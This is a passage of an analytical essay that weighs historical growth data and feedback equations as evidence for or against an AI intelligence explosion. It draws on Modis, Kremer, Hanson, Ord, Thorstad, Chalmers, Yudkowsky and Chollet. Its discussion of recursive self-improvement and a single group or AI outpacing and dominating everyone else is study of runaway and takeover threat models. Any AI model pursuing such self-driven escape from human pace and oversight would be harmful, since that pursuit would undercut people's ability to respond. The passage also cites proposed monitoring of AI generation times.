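The appendix to that article includes the raw lists, which are less alike than the combined chart makes them seem. The *Britannica* list contains no technology and ends with an ice age, the advent of modern humans and the present. The museum's list ends with the invention of writing 6,300 years ago, the pyramids 4,600 years ago and Columbus 508 years ago, so the gaps between its last events get longer.

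The most telling list is Sagan's. Its milestones come every 400 or 500 years from the first dynasties of Egypt and Sumer to the present, with no acceleration across ten successive gaps. This is because Sagan had compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, in which one second represents about 475 years. Modis suspects that he simply listed what happened in each second. Filling equal intervals produces a steady pace, just as filling intervals that get shorter towards the present would produce acceleration.

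Modis's own method has this problem too. He merged 302 dates into 28 milestones by sorting them into time slots that grow longer going back, chosen so that each slot caught one cluster of events. Then he needed a measure of how much each milestone had added to the complexity of the world. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all milestones were equally important. This gives

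ΔC = I / ΔT

where ΔC is the added complexity, I the importance, which is the same for every milestone, and ΔT the time to the next milestone. If the gap halves, the added complexity doubles, by definition. "Milestone" has no unit, and the assumption of equal importance takes the place of one. It means, for instance, that the internet counts for as much as the first multicellular life.

Modis uses nearly the same data as Kurzweil but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks natural growth always follows an S-curve, and what looks exponential is the early part of one. He also objects to Kurzweil's remark that technology is reaching the "knee" of its curve, where growth becomes explosive. When Modis plots the same exponential curve at four different vertical scales, the apparent knee moves from time 70 to time 7.

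When Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the 28 milestones, the S-curve did somewhat better, and put the fastest change around 1990. The exponential predicted the next milestone in 13.4 years, another 6.3 years later, another 3 years after that, and all future milestones within 26 years. In a later update, Modis pointed out that the milestones due in 2008, 2015 and 2018 had not appeared. The S-curve put the next one around 2033. But Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone that has already arrived, and puts the next around 2050. If AI is a milestone, it came earlier than the S-curve predicted, but no measurement can settle whether it is one. The peak has also moved. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, suggests that complexity may be at its historical peak now, and that the slowdown may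 come soon.

Extrapolating an S-curve is no safer than extrapolating an exponential. Modis's S-curve for world population levels off at 9 billion people when fitted to twentieth-century data, but at 1.75 trillion when fitted to the past two thousand years in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012).

A different selection of events can easily reverse the result. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), which doesn't discuss the lists, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, names the information age and the birth-control pill as the main changes he has seen, and concludes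 that progress has slowed. One reader replied with a long list of changes since about 1957, including pocket calculators, pacemakers, role-playing games and white dental fillings. Because neither of them uses a unit to measure change, either can make their case look stronger by adding items.

### Kremer's million years of population

Population is a better test, because people can be counted, at least in principle. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published the best-known case for a single curve, using estimates of world population from a million years ago to 1990. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Kremer took several of his figures for the time before 10,000 BCE from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey, and used United Nations figures from 1920 onwards. For most of the period between, he used a historical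 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones.

His model has two parts. First, anyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. Second, for most of history, people had more children whenever better technology let them feed more, until living standards fell back to their earlier level. Population therefore kept pace with technology. Together, these imply that population's growth rate should be proportional to its size. If it took 1,000 years to go from 100 million people to 200 million, it should take 500 years to reach 400 million and another 250 to reach 800 million. This pattern is called hyperbolic growth and is covered mathematically in the next section.

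Kremer found that the proportional relation fitted his figures well. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other after the last ice age, and found that technology had advanced further in those with more people.

This is the most respectable evidence for a long-run feedback loop, but the loop depends on the number of people. Better technology feeds more inventors, who come up with more ideas. The model works even if better tools don't make each inventor more productive.

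### Hanson's three modes

The economist Robin Hanson saw a few separate eras where Kremer saw one curve. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, used a history of world output by the economist Brad De Long. Hanson found that three exponential growth modes described it reasonably well:

| Growth mode | Approximate time for output to double |
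|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 900 years |
| Industry | 15 years |

The growth rate rises from one growth mode to the next, by a factor of roughly 250 with farming and 60 with industry. Output itself need not jump at either transition.

Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* quotes Hanson's estimate of what another such change would do. Growth would speed up 60 to 250 times, and the world economy would soon take "somewhere from a week to a month" to double. (Dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks, so the shorter times must start from a faster industrial rate.) If the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would begin to double every year within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a million-fold over the next two years.

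Two past jumps don't constrain the size of a third very much. In June 1998, Hanson's post *Long-Run Growth Trends* put the next doubling time between a month and four years. The Foresight essay makes a different guess from the same history. The second jump was about a quarter the size of the first, so the third might be a quarter the size of the second, or 15-fold, which would make the economy double in one year. The estimates in this section range from a week to four years, a factor of about 200.

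De Long's series is also not fully independent of Kremer's. Nobody recorded world output in the Stone Age, so De Long estimated it partly from population figures. An error in the early population figures therefore affects both curves.

### One curve or a few steps?

Those early figures are very poor. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. McEvedy and Jones joked that they hadn't pulled their figures out of the sky, or "not often". They frequently inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, so using their population figures to measure the economy is partly circular.

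Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he doubts that this continued an older trend. He thinks a one-off transition explains the speed-up at least as well. When he ran a regression on the population data up to 1700, he couldn't rule out plain exponential growth. He estimated that each doubling of population changed the growth rate by between a fall of 13 percent and a rise of 41 percent. Under Kremer's relation, it would have risen by 100 percent. Garfinkel puts little weight on the result, because he doesn't trust the data as evidence for or against acceleration.

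The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this criticism in his replies to Garfinkel, but he argued that even rough numbers show growth must have sped up at some point after farming began. If population grew five-fold between the years 1 and 1700, the same steady rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth over the 10,000 years before the year 1. With 150 million people in the year 1, that would mean fewer than 12,000 people on Earth when farming began, which is far too few. Garfinkel's doubts about the data weaken even this argument. If population only doubled between 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth over the earlier period and a starting population of 1.5 million, which is believable.

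They also disagreed about which account to favour by default. Christiano preferred continuous acceleration because it is simpler. Three separate exponentials need more adjustable numbers, so they should fit better even if they are wrong, yet they fit the period after 1500 badly. Garfinkel argued from differences in how the economies worked. Farmers could clear land, build up herds and spread new crops, which foragers mostly couldn't. Industrial economies had fossil fuels, modern finance and organised research. Christiano replied that a long list of changes makes a sudden step less likely, unless there is some reason for them to happen together. Garfinkel thought one change could have set off another. For example, growing trade may have raised English wages, which would have made it worth inventing machines that saved labour and ran on cheap coal.

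David Roodman, who had built a statistical version of the smooth curve, took a position between them. In his reply to Garfinkel, he pointed out that the formula reaches infinity if bigger economies have any lasting tendency to grow faster, even if their growth rate isn't proportional to their size. He estimated that each doubling of world output since 10,000 BCE raised the growth rate by about 46 percent. But when he fitted his model to the data up to 1700, it gave about a one-in-ten chance of output being as high as it was in 1820. Roodman took this as a sign that growth may accelerate in episodes, but the evidence is weak because a one-in-ten result is not very surprising.

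Historians could distinguish smooth acceleration from a series of steps by checking whether growth sped up within the farming era, say between 3000 BCE and 1500 CE, as it should have only if the acceleration was smooth. But the data for those years are widely distrusted. Modis's milestones are questionable evidence, but they look more like steps. He saw at least seven, separated by long stretches of roughly constant pace, including the twentieth century.

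If growth has followed one smooth curve, the feedback has been at work all along and should continue without any special invention. That supports step 2, but it makes a machine that designs machines just one more invention along the curve. If growth has instead sped up in jumps, such a machine could cause the next jump, which fits step 3. But then most tools made no difference to the growth rate. On Hanson's account, output kept doubling about every 900 years during the farming era, even though people invented the plough, the water wheel and the printing press in that time.

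Roodman notes, however, that a series of steps can also end in a singularity if each new mode arrives sooner and runs faster than the last.

### The record since the 1960s

*Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* notes that world population left its hyperbolic path in the mid-1960s. There were then about 3.3 billion people, and the population was growing by roughly 2 percent a year. By the United Nations' 2024 estimates, there are 8.2 billion, and growth is less than 1 percent a year. Under Kremer's relation, the rate should now be about 5 percent. Growth probably slowed because the second part of his model stopped holding. As people grew richer, they had fewer children, so better technology no longer produced more inventors in the same way.

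Economic growth didn't keep accelerating either. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes growth as roughly constant since 1900, after a long rise. In the United States, output per hour worked grew about 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, but only about 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. Output per hour rose more than 2 percent in 2024, but single years vary too much to establish a new trend.

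Some economists blame a slowdown in invention. The Fabius Maximus blog post *The next singularity will change everything* (2019) cites Tyler Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* and Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. It adds that growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, peaked in the 1940s, although there are now far more researchers. If so, each researcher contributes less to growth than before, despite having much better tools.

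The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, questions the revived fear of stagnation on historical grounds. He has argued elsewhere that better instruments lead to scientific discoveries, which lead to better instruments, a claim close to the tool-making argument. Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, a research funder, observes that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. He thinks it impossible to be sure whether the current slowdown will end the same way.

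Productivity is an imperfect measure of invention, as it was in early modern England. Nordmann objects to treating economic growth since 1750 as technical progress, because some of that growth came from new markets and a finer division of labour. The same objection applies to treating the slowdown as a decline in invention, because bad policy or a shift towards services can hold productivity back even if inventors are doing as well as ever.

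Even so, these decades fit poorly with step 2. From the early 1970s, the number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every two years, and engineers used each generation of computers to design the next. It is hard to think of a tool-making tool that improved faster or for longer. In Kremer's terms, though, computers helped existing inventors rather than adding new ones, and people still had to do everything the machines couldn't. Coefficient Giving's report finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers very effectively, because output can then go into building more of those machines, much as food once went into raising more people.

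## How strong must the feedback be to run away?

Better computers can help engineers design the next generation without making economic growth accelerate. Whether technology runs away depends on how much tools help to make other tools, and the claim that they help doesn't specify the amount.

Economists often express the size as a power:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the pace at the start. The power r is the returns parameter. When A doubles, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^r, which is about 1.4 if r is 0.5, exactly 2 if r is 1, and about 2.8 if r is 1.5. In all three cases, better tools speed up the making of new tools. If r is 0, they make no difference, and technology gains the same amount every year.

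### The same loop at different strengths

Starting from A = 1, the solutions are:

- if r = 1, A = e^(kt)
- for any other r, A = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r))

When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is below 1, growth is slower than that. When r is above 1, the expression in square brackets shrinks as time passes, and A goes to infinity when the expression reaches zero. This happens at the date

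t* = 1 / ((r − 1)k)

Suppose k is 0.05 a year, so that technology improves by 5 percent a year at first.

| Returns parameter | After 20 years | After 39 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1,600 | no finite value |

With r at 0.5, the yearly gain doubles over the 40 years, from 0.05 to 0.10. People would be right to say that better tools were helping them improve their technology faster than ever. But the level of technology quadruples over the same period, so the percentage growth rate halves, from 5 percent to 2.5 percent.

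With r at 1.5, the growth rate rises with the level of technology. After 20 years it is 10 percent a year, and after 39 years it is 200 percent a year. Even so, halfway to the singularity, technology is less than twice as advanced as it would be with r at 0.5. Most of the difference appears in the last few years before the singularity.

The roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, was surprised that raising the power from 1 to 2 produced a singularity. He then found that any power r above 1 produces one, though the singularity comes later as r gets closer to 1. In the example, it comes after 200 years if r is 1.1 and after 2,000 years if r is 1.01.

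Measuring r that finely would be hard. After 39 years, the level of technology is 5.9 if r is 0.9 and 8.8 if r is 1.1. Only the second path leads to a singularity, but an observer could easily mistake either for an exponential because the level of technology can only be measured roughly.

### When ideas get harder to find

The equation doesn't explain why r should have one value rather than another. The economist Charles Jones offered an explanation in 1995, with a model that the philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes as

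dA/dt = δL^λA^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The power λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, for example, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them work on the same ideas or get in each other's way. The power β allows for ideas becoming harder to find, which economists call "fishing out" because people catch the easy ideas first.

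If the number of researchers stays constant, r is 1 − β. Since β is above zero, r is below 1, and technology grows more slowly than an exponential. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential population growth, which supplied ever more researchers. The feedback loop runs through people, as in Kremer's model of world population.

In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in a range of industries, products and firms. They treated growth as research effort multiplied by research productivity, so if effort rises and growth doesn't, productivity must have fallen. In their best-known case, Moore's law, they found that each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

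This figure gives a rough value for r. It covers 1971 to 2014, according to *Against the singularity hypothesis* by the philosopher Thorstad (2024). At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled 21 or 22 times in that period, so each doubling took about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. If no effort was duplicated, β is about 0.19, and r is about 0.81 for a fixed number of researchers. By this formula, if the industry had kept its 1971 workforce, the number of transistors on a chip would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of about 3 million-fold.

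Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in every case they examined. Thorstad adds the example of medicines. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Stricter testing probably accounts for part of that fall, but regulation is unlikely to explain the fall in research productivity for chips.

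These are figures for human researchers, whose numbers don't rise automatically when chips improve. If AI does the research, better technology can supply more researchers directly. Ord, following several recent economic models, sets the amount of research labour equal to C, the computing power available for research, times A, which now stands for how efficiently AI uses that power. Replacing L with CA gives

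dA/dt = δC^λA^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays constant, r is now 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 when λ is larger than β. So growth runs away if the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find.

In theory, chips pass this test easily. Each doubling needed about 14 percent more researchers than the last, but if the researchers run on chips, a doubling could supply about 100 percent more. With the same β and no duplicated effort, r rises from 0.81 when a fixed number of people do the research to 1.81 when chips do it. Falling research productivity therefore does not in itself rule out a runaway, because r can still be well above 1.

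The higher figure generously assumes that AI does all the research, that research requires only thinking, and that each new design replaces the old chips at once. In reality, someone would have to build or refit a factory, make the new chips and install them. AI software needs no new factory, but estimates of its r are uncertain.

This model is also not quite what Good had in mind. Ord points out that its machines become cheaper to run, and so more numerous, but no cleverer, which he calls a labour explosion. He thinks the model gives something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But it does not describe the intelligence explosion itself.

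### Can strong returns last?

A runaway requires strong returns that last, and Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion have not shown that returns would stay strong. As an example of the growth they assume, he cites a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such growth is so unusual that people should give it a low probability until they see very strong evidence.

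He also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow, one of which is that ideas get harder to find. He argues that this difficulty comes from the problems and not the people working on them, so machine researchers would face it too, and that even a small effect would become large over many rounds of improvement. He is right that machines would face it, but Jones's equation already includes this compounding effect, and r can still be above 1. For the objection to succeed, ideas would have to get harder to find faster than the equation assumes as technology advances, or machines would have to add less to research than it assumes.

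Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mining, new factories and a lot of electricity, and he doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient at short notice.

Chip-making also faces physical and financial limits. Packing more transistors into the same area takes more power and risks overheating the chip. New chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. r could still be above 1 for a while, but these limits make it unlikely to stay there however far technology advances.

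Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially, but performance improved only linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad finds implausible.

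However, this argument depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which Ord explains is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten. A steady rise in Elo points is therefore an exponential rise in the odds, and Ord sees no clear reason to treat either one as the true measure of progress.

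Defenders of the explosion have the same problem. Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore limits it to scales that roughly match what people usually mean by "far more intelligent". He also offers a version that replaces intelligence with a narrower ability, such as programming. This version needs only an ability that helps create systems with more of the same ability, and some link between that ability and the others people care about.

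Some scales can even reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. A machine that fails at one task in 100 completes about 100 tasks between failures, and one that fails at one in 1,000 completes about 1,000. Raising the success rate from 99.9 percent to 100 percent then takes the score from about 1,000 to infinity. Ord sees a similar problem with the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress from the research group METR. It gives the length of the computer tasks that AI can complete, and it has been growing exponentially or faster. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at tasks of that kind, but could still be worse than people at others.

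Chalmers defends lasting growth mainly with what he calls the proportionality thesis, that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks a 10 percent improvement in one generation would probably lead to an improvement of well over 10 percent in the next. As evidence, he argues that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet helped to create the computer, while the average person would have created nothing of importance.

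This is weak evidence. Thorstad replies that it is a single case from the start of computing, when nobody had yet used up the easy ideas. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example doesn't show that intelligence is what matters for design. It's also unclear whether Turing's machines could design other machines, and the loop can't continue unless they could.

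Chalmers accepts that the thesis could fail because the gains might shrink from one generation to the next. But he needs it to hold only long enough to produce machines far beyond human intelligence. If "far beyond" means a hundred times as intelligent, 49 gains of 10 percent would be enough. Thorstad's doubts about indefinite growth don't refute this much more modest claim. However, the example of Turing doesn't show that even 49 such gains in a row are likely.

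The proportionality thesis also leaves open how long each generation takes. If every generation is 10 percent better than the last and takes two years to design, growth is exponential, but machines take 98 years to become a hundred times as intelligent.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this result comes from representing the feedback as a power of A and does not hold in general.

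A singularity requires the times for successive doublings to add up to a finite total. If r is 1.5 and k is 0.05, the level doubles in 11.7 years, then in 8.3, then in 5.9. Each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so the endless series adds up to 40 years. But if doubling times shrink slowly enough, they can shrink forever without having a finite total.

Kurzweil preferred a formula with this property. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he notes that any power above 1 leads to a singularity. But he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world that seems to have finite matter and energy, and he thinks that past trends fit a different formula better:

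dW/dt = W + W ln W

Here W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The extra term, W ln W, represents a network effect. When the internet's user base doubles, it becomes more useful to each user, but not twice as useful. Kurzweil assumes that its value to each user is proportional to the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value is proportional to the number of users times its logarithm. Ord independently arrived at a similar formula for AI researchers who each benefit slightly from having more colleagues.

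The result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. (The appendix prints a solution for W ln W alone, while Moravec gives the correct one for the full formula. Both have the same general shape.) If the level starts at 1 and initially grows by 5 percent a year, as in the earlier example, the first three doublings take 10.5, 6.9 and 5.1 years. Later doublings keep getting shorter, but the total time they take is infinite, so the level never becomes infinite at a finite date.

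| Formula | After 20 years | After 39 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns parameter of 1.5 | 4 | 1,600 | no finite value |
| Kurzweil's formula | 5.6 | 415 | about 190 million |

Kurzweil's formula is ahead for the first 37 years, so anyone comparing the two in year 30 would probably be wrong about which one was heading for a singularity. Ord gives another example, in which a measure of AI grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the monthly growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points each month, the measure would stay finite at every date, but a forecaster using the standard equation might conclude that a singularity was coming.

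Past growth cannot settle whether the feedback will run away, because a singularity depends on how the feedback behaves at levels nobody has reached. In Ord's view, a measured r above 1 is evidence for a runaway and an r below 1 is evidence against it, but neither is conclusive.

With smooth equations like these, growth is faster than exponential without ever reaching a singularity only in a narrow range of cases. A little duplicated effort, or ideas that are slightly harder to find, could slow growth to exponential or below, and slightly stronger feedback could produce a singularity. Faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity becomes much more likely once the equations allow for delays.

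### How long the loop takes

The equations so far assume that every improvement feeds back immediately, but every real loop has a delay. AI developers have to train a new model before they can use it to help design the next one. The generation times Ord gives range from seconds for improving the software around a model, to months for improving the main stage of its training, to decades for replacing the most advanced method of printing chips.

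Delays make a large difference near a singularity. In the example with r at 1.5, suppose that improvements arrive only once a year, and that each year's gain depends on the level at the start of the year. After 39 years the level is about 90 instead of 1,600, and after 40 years it is about 134 instead of infinite. Growth is still extremely fast, and by year 50 the level is above 500 billion. But the level is finite in every year, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

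This is true however strong the feedback is, as long as the generation time doesn't shrink towards zero. Ord proves that, in a loop that proceeds in steps, a singularity requires two things:

- The generation times must have a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- The level must eventually pass every limit.

A singularity requires the rounds to shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If they take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, about 12,000 fit into the first ten years, but the number completed by any given date is always finite. If they take 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. Adding just 1 to the level in each round would then be enough for a singularity, whereas even enormous gains would not produce one if the rounds shortened too slowly.

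The doublings in Solomonoff's speed explosion take two years, one year, six months and so on, shortening quickly enough to reach a singularity at the end of year 4. Ord notes Moravec's later finding that speed doesn't have to double with each generation. The loop still reaches a singularity if the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first and the hundredth is 10,000 times as fast, but not if they are only 10 and 100 times as fast.

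Solomonoff's original model was more complicated. In Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the research community is twice as large, and the cost halves every two years. How quickly the artificial community grows depends on spending:

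dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733c

Here c is the size of the whole community relative to the human one, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending. An R of 1 means spending enough each year, at the starting price, to add as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have. With the constant 0.1733, x doubles every four years if the community stays at its original size.

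The model goes to infinity in less than five years if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1, and more than 21 years if R is 0.01. Cutting spending by a factor of 100 delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it, because the feedback is strong. Once the community is large, its rate of growth is roughly proportional to the square of its size (r = 2).

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that when infinities like this occur in science, they usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He worried most about the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since earlier price drops had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He could see enough new technologies coming for several more tenfold improvements. Beyond those, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought that the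 research community would very probably grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

His equations also assume that new computing power is available as soon as someone pays for it. In practice, some part of the loop always takes time. If no doubling in the simpler version can take less than three months, the first four doublings are unaffected and every later one takes three months.

| Time from the start | Speed without a floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
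|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | no finite value | 32 times |
| 5 years | no finite value | 512 times |
| 10 years | no finite value | about 540 million times |

The two versions are identical for the first three years and nine months. Then one goes to infinity within three months, and the other settles into exponential growth. That growth is still very fast, with speed increasing 16-fold every year, compared with about 1.4-fold at the start. Thorstad is right that exponential growth can be too slow for an explosion. Becoming 1,000 times faster takes 20 years if speed doubles every two years, but only two and a half years if it doubles every three months.

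Bottlenecks could easily create a floor like this. If an eighth of the original two-year loop is work that nobody can speed up, such as making chips or waiting for experimental results, the loop can never take less than three months. Ord thinks some floor is very likely. The loops that take only seconds affect a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would soon run out of improvements unless the slower loops advanced as well.

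He describes how an explosion might unfold if the generation time has a minimum. Technology grows exponentially at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Eventually technology approaches some limit and levels off, so the path looks like an S-curve with an unusually steep middle. There is no singularity in the mathematical sense at any stage.

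Progress can be fast and dangerous without running away. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and then had no further effect, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. This would be a change of rate, not a runaway in the tool-making argument's sense, but people would have a tenth of the time to respond to each development.

Generation time may be the easiest quantity in these models to observe. A company knows how long it takes to train a model and put it to work on the next one, while r depends on a scale for technology that nobody agrees on. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. Governments could then see whether those times were getting shorter and whether they were approaching a minimum.

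## Is AI a different kind of tool from a lathe or a compiler?

The equations for feedback apply equally to lathes, compilers and AI. Step 3 of the tool-making argument is that a machine that designs machines is the next tool in this series, and by far the strongest. Critics often accept that AI is the next tool but use this to dispute that it is by far the strongest. They argue that people should expect roughly what they got from earlier tool-making tools, which was improvement without an explosion.

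*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the same disagreement among people who watch AI researchers use AI in their work. Some see the start of the feedback loop that Good described, while others see the more ordinary use of new tools in work that people still direct.

### A firm whose tools improve one another

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. ("Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.)

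In a thought experiment, Hanson said that tool A aids tool B if people use A to improve B. These links can form a cycle where A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A. If the cycle is short and the help is strong, all the tools can improve quickly for a while. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement. He thought such storms usually run out soon, and that no more than three in history had lastingly changed the growth rate of the world economy.

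He then imagined a company, UberTool, that asks an investor for millions to push a set of tools through such a storm. UberTool would keep its best tools to itself and use them to make its own developers more productive, until its costs were so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

His test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, the person he knew of who had come closest to trying it. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed using computers to augment human intellect, by which he meant "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation" (quoted in Nielsen 2015). His laboratory built tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968, he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse most of them had seen, along with video conferencing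 and hypertext, the linked text that the web later relied on. Engelbart knew years before almost anyone else what the tools would look like, and he had a skilled team to build them, though he never suggested that his team could take over the world.

In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson notes that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Their tools don't seem to have made them radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a good tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use such tools. He asks why, if the UberTool plan is unreasonable, it is reasonable to expect a small team of AIs, or a single one, to succeed at it.

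Engelbart's team was only one laboratory, and it ran out of money. Its fate is a better test of whether one group can leave everyone else behind than of whether tools can speed up invention in general, which is all step 3 requires. There is stronger evidence for continuity in the fact that the mouse and hypertext eventually reached a huge community of builders and users, as Hanson's explanation requires, and productivity still didn't take off.

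### What is it that improves itself?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. Many critics of step 3 take it to be something much larger than a machine.

Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that a large collection of tools, with people as one component, has long designed the next tools. Programs already make drawings and calculations that no person could, so superhuman abilities help to build more superhuman abilities. Vinding quotes a 2010 essay by Ramez Naam, a software engineer and science fiction author, that uses the chip maker Intel as an example. Intel's engineers use its faster chips to design the next ones, but Naam observed that the company's percentage growth had slowed as it got larger, like that of most big technology companies.

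A company's growth is a poor measure of how well it designs things, because it also depends on competitors and demand for chips. But at Intel, machines have helped design better machines without an explosion, and a proponent of step 3 has to explain why AI would be different.

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, went further in a 2017 essay, arguing that an intelligence explosion was impossible. He held that people's ability to solve problems lies mostly outside their heads, in books, computers, mathematics and other people. No individual could therefore build a superhuman AI, though civilisation might, and no single AI could build its own successor for the same reason. In his view, the loop has been running for a long time, and better brains would not make it a different kind of process. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply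 to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works.

Chollet's main example was science, which he thought was the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI. Scientists use what they have discovered to discover more. Yet he judged that physicists made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, and that medicine had improved at a steady rate for decades. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields.

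Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science but disagreed about the cause. He blamed bureaucracy and the need for every new scientist to learn everything from the beginning. A machine whose knowledge could be copied would avoid the second problem. He also pointed out that the world economy is full of feedback loops and grows exponentially, although Chollet had said such systems could not do so in practice. Yudkowsky is right about that, but people who expect continuity already have in mind exponential growth of a few percent a year. Nobody has a unit of discovery that would show whether progress in physics was linear.

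Another critic, the science fiction author Ted Chiang, disputes the idea that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves. Olsen describes Chiang's essay on the subject, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

Compilers are the most familiar programs that produce programs. In the 1950s, many programmers doubted that a compiler could match code written by hand. Haldar's history of that resistance cites a 1958 survey which found that the compiler for Fortran, an early programming language, had produced over half of all the code running on IBM's computers. By one measure, then, machines were writing most of the code nearly seventy years ago. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software.

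The two figures measure different things. A Fortran programmer had already worked out every step, and the compiler only translated those steps. Claude can start from a short request and work out many of the steps itself. But the Fortran case shows that a machine can take over most of the writing while people still do the inventing.

### The brain that does the inventing

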